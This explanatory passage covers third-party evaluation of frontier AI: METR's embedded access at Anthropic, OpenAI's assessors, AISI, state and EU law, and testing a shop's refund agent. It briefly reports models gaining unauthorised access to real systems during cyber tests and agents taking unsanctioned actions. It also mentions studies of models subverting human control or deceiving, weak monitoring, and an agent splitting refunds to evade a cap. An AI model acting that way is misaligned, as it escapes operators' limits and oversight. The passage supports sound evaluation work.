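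Evaluators may depend on the developer for access. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives them. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

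METR's lack of authority is a stronger concern than its social ties to Anthropic. It has published several findings that were unwelcome to Anthropic, so those ties haven't kept it from criticising the company. But it can't stop a release or make Anthropic hand over a document. Evaluators placed inside a company learn more, but they also have more access to lose.

### Current arrangements

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same on 12 September, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

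Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun receiving this access. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions in the team's reports but can't veto the reports. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

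OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has an agreed scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert human control during training, testing and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

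NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz agrees, but welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily. An agreed scope can help a small team finish its work, but it also lets a developer exclude a weak area from testing. Apollo's right to explain publicly what limited its work partly remedies this, because readers can learn what it couldn't examine.

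Governments also test models, as AISI does in the UK. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) analyses the July test in which agents took unsanctioned actions, so readers can compare the developer's account with AISI's.

In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government early access to the most advanced models. The main arrangements compare as follows:

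| Arrangement | Access | Control over publication | Money and conflicts of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with internal tools | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | METR took no payment for its November assessment but used Anthropic's models free of charge |
| OpenAI's four assessors | On site, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays | OpenAI's rules cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods |
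| AISI | Models without misuse filters | AISI publishes its own reports | Public money |
| US government | Models up to 30 days before release | The government has refused to release information on the framework | Public money |

These checks overlap more than the table shows. METR appears in the first two rows, partners with AISI, and gives technical help to the European AI Office. If METR's methods miss a type of problem, several of these checks may miss it too.

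### What METR's reviews found

In October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning aims or behaviour that conflict with what people intended. The work predated the new access and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of its report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

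Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to its safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

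METR and Anthropic agreed that the risk was low, but their reasons have different implications for the next model. If the risk is low because of good safeguards, it may stay low as models improve, but if it is low because the models' abilities are limited, it will probably rise with every new model unless the safeguards improve as well.

METR (2026) had reached a similar result in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk from models that automate research. It agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its own staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

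*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR received internal training data, benchmark scores for unreleased models and time with researchers for its November assessment of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. The benchmark scores alone gave 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, so the choice of method mattered more than the uncertainty in the scores.

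Access also revealed that Anthropic's public report in August, though accurate, left out how close its estimate of the speed-up from AI was to twofold. It described the speed-up as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, although Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

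In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. According to METR, the company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to say whether its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It still wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

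Anthropic's reason is plausible, since describing how one company speeds up its research could help its competitors. But the more a developer redacts, the more readers have to trust the evaluator, and the more the evaluator's independence matters. Redactions on this scale aren't inevitable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that, with noted exceptions, the companies had held back nothing important to its conclusions.

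Preparing for an outside review can also uncover mistakes. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cyber security tests and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this search missed a set of records that contained a fourth incident. Staff noticed the omission in August while gathering material for METR. A search of 481 million records then found no other incidents of similar severity.

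The same case shows that outside testers also make mistakes. One evaluation partner built the tests in all four incidents. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the tests connected to the open internet.

### What the law requires

Three US states have passed laws on the safety of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models. The Paypers (2026), in *New York RAISE Act*, and the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describe their main requirements:

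| Law | In force | Main duties of large developers | Outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days | Developers must disclose how far they involved outside evaluators, but needn't involve any |
| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | No annual audit |
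| Illinois, SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Similar to California's | Independent audits every year from 2028 |

Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of these developers, but until 2028 a developer can comply with all three laws without letting an outsider test anything.

The federal framework is officially voluntary, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that it works like a licensing system in practice. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. METR has no such authority. But the government hasn't released information on the framework, so outsiders can't judge whether its tests are any good.

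The European Union's AI Act takes a different approach and regulates AI systems by their use. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider, usually the company that developed it, must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43 of the Act sets out who does the assessing:

- For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants or judging creditworthiness, providers assess themselves. They check their own quality management, technical documentation and development process.
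- For biometric systems, such as face recognition, an approved outside body must do the assessment unless the provider has fully applied official standards. A provider that has applied them may choose to assess itself.
- For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the existing rules for the product apply. These often require an outside body.

These duties take effect on the same postponed dates as the Act's rules on human oversight, starting in December 2027. Self-assessment provides none of the three kinds of independence, but it creates a record that an authority can inspect later, and a provider who knows this has a reason to be careful.

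### Who tests the deployed agent

Nearly all the tests and US rules described so far concern frontier models and the companies that build them. The refund agent combines one of these models with a harness, a set of tools and permissions that the shop chose. METR may know a lot about the model, but it has never seen the payment tool, the £200 cap or the database that lists two kettles. AISI's tests resemble the shop's situation even less, because AISI switches off filters that the shop's agent would normally have.

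Tests of the model are still useful to the shop, because a model that often invents results in METR's tests will probably also invent them when handling refunds. But Apollo's point that risk depends on the procedures around a model applies to a shop as much as to an AI company. PocketOS lost its database because of an overly powerful access token and backups in the wrong place, and testing the model alone would not have found either problem.

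The EU's conformity assessment covers the model and the system built on it together. A company that builds a system for screening job applicants on another company's model, and puts it into service under its own name, counts as the provider and has to assess the whole system. But the refund agent probably isn't high-risk, so the shop wouldn't have this duty.

Evaluators like METR can't fill this gap by testing every agent. The November assessment took about 27 weeks of one person's work to answer one main question about one company. Under a more realistic plan, outside evaluators would test the model, a company that sells the same refund agent to many shops would pay for an independent test of the harness and standard tools, and each shop would test its own instructions, permissions and data.

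A shop can make its testing partly independent without hiring an outsider. An employee who didn't write the agent's instructions can choose the test complaints, judge the results and report to the owner instead of the manager who wants the agent in use by Christmas. The owner can also set aside the hours for the test in advance. The degree of independence should depend on the possible harm. The aviation software standard DO-178C, which Sion and April cite, likewise requires more independent verification for more critical software. An agent that pays refunds of up to £200 may need only this employee, while a bank that screens customers against sanctions lists has good reason to hire an outsider.

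The shop also has to decide when to test again. The AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a substantial modification, meaning a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Feng and colleagues propose stricter certificates, which would lapse whenever the agent's tools or environment changed.

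Running the full test after every change would take a lot of time. Suppose the shop gets a new model four times a year, rewrites the instructions every month and changes a tool every other month, for a total of 22 changes a year. Checking 300 test refunds at three minutes each takes 15 hours, so testing every change in full would take 330 hours a year, or about eight weeks of full-time work.

The shop could save most of that time by matching each test to what the change might affect. A new model or payment tool can introduce errors that earlier tests never covered, so either calls for the full test. A friendlier opening line in the agent's emails may need a test on only 30 complaints. Lowering the payment cap to £100 reduces the largest payment the agent can make, but the shop should still check that the agent doesn't start splitting a £150 refund into two payments.

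If the shop uses a model over the internet, the developer may replace the model without the shop noticing. The shop should therefore choose a fixed version if the developer offers one, and otherwise ask for notice before each update so that it has time to test.
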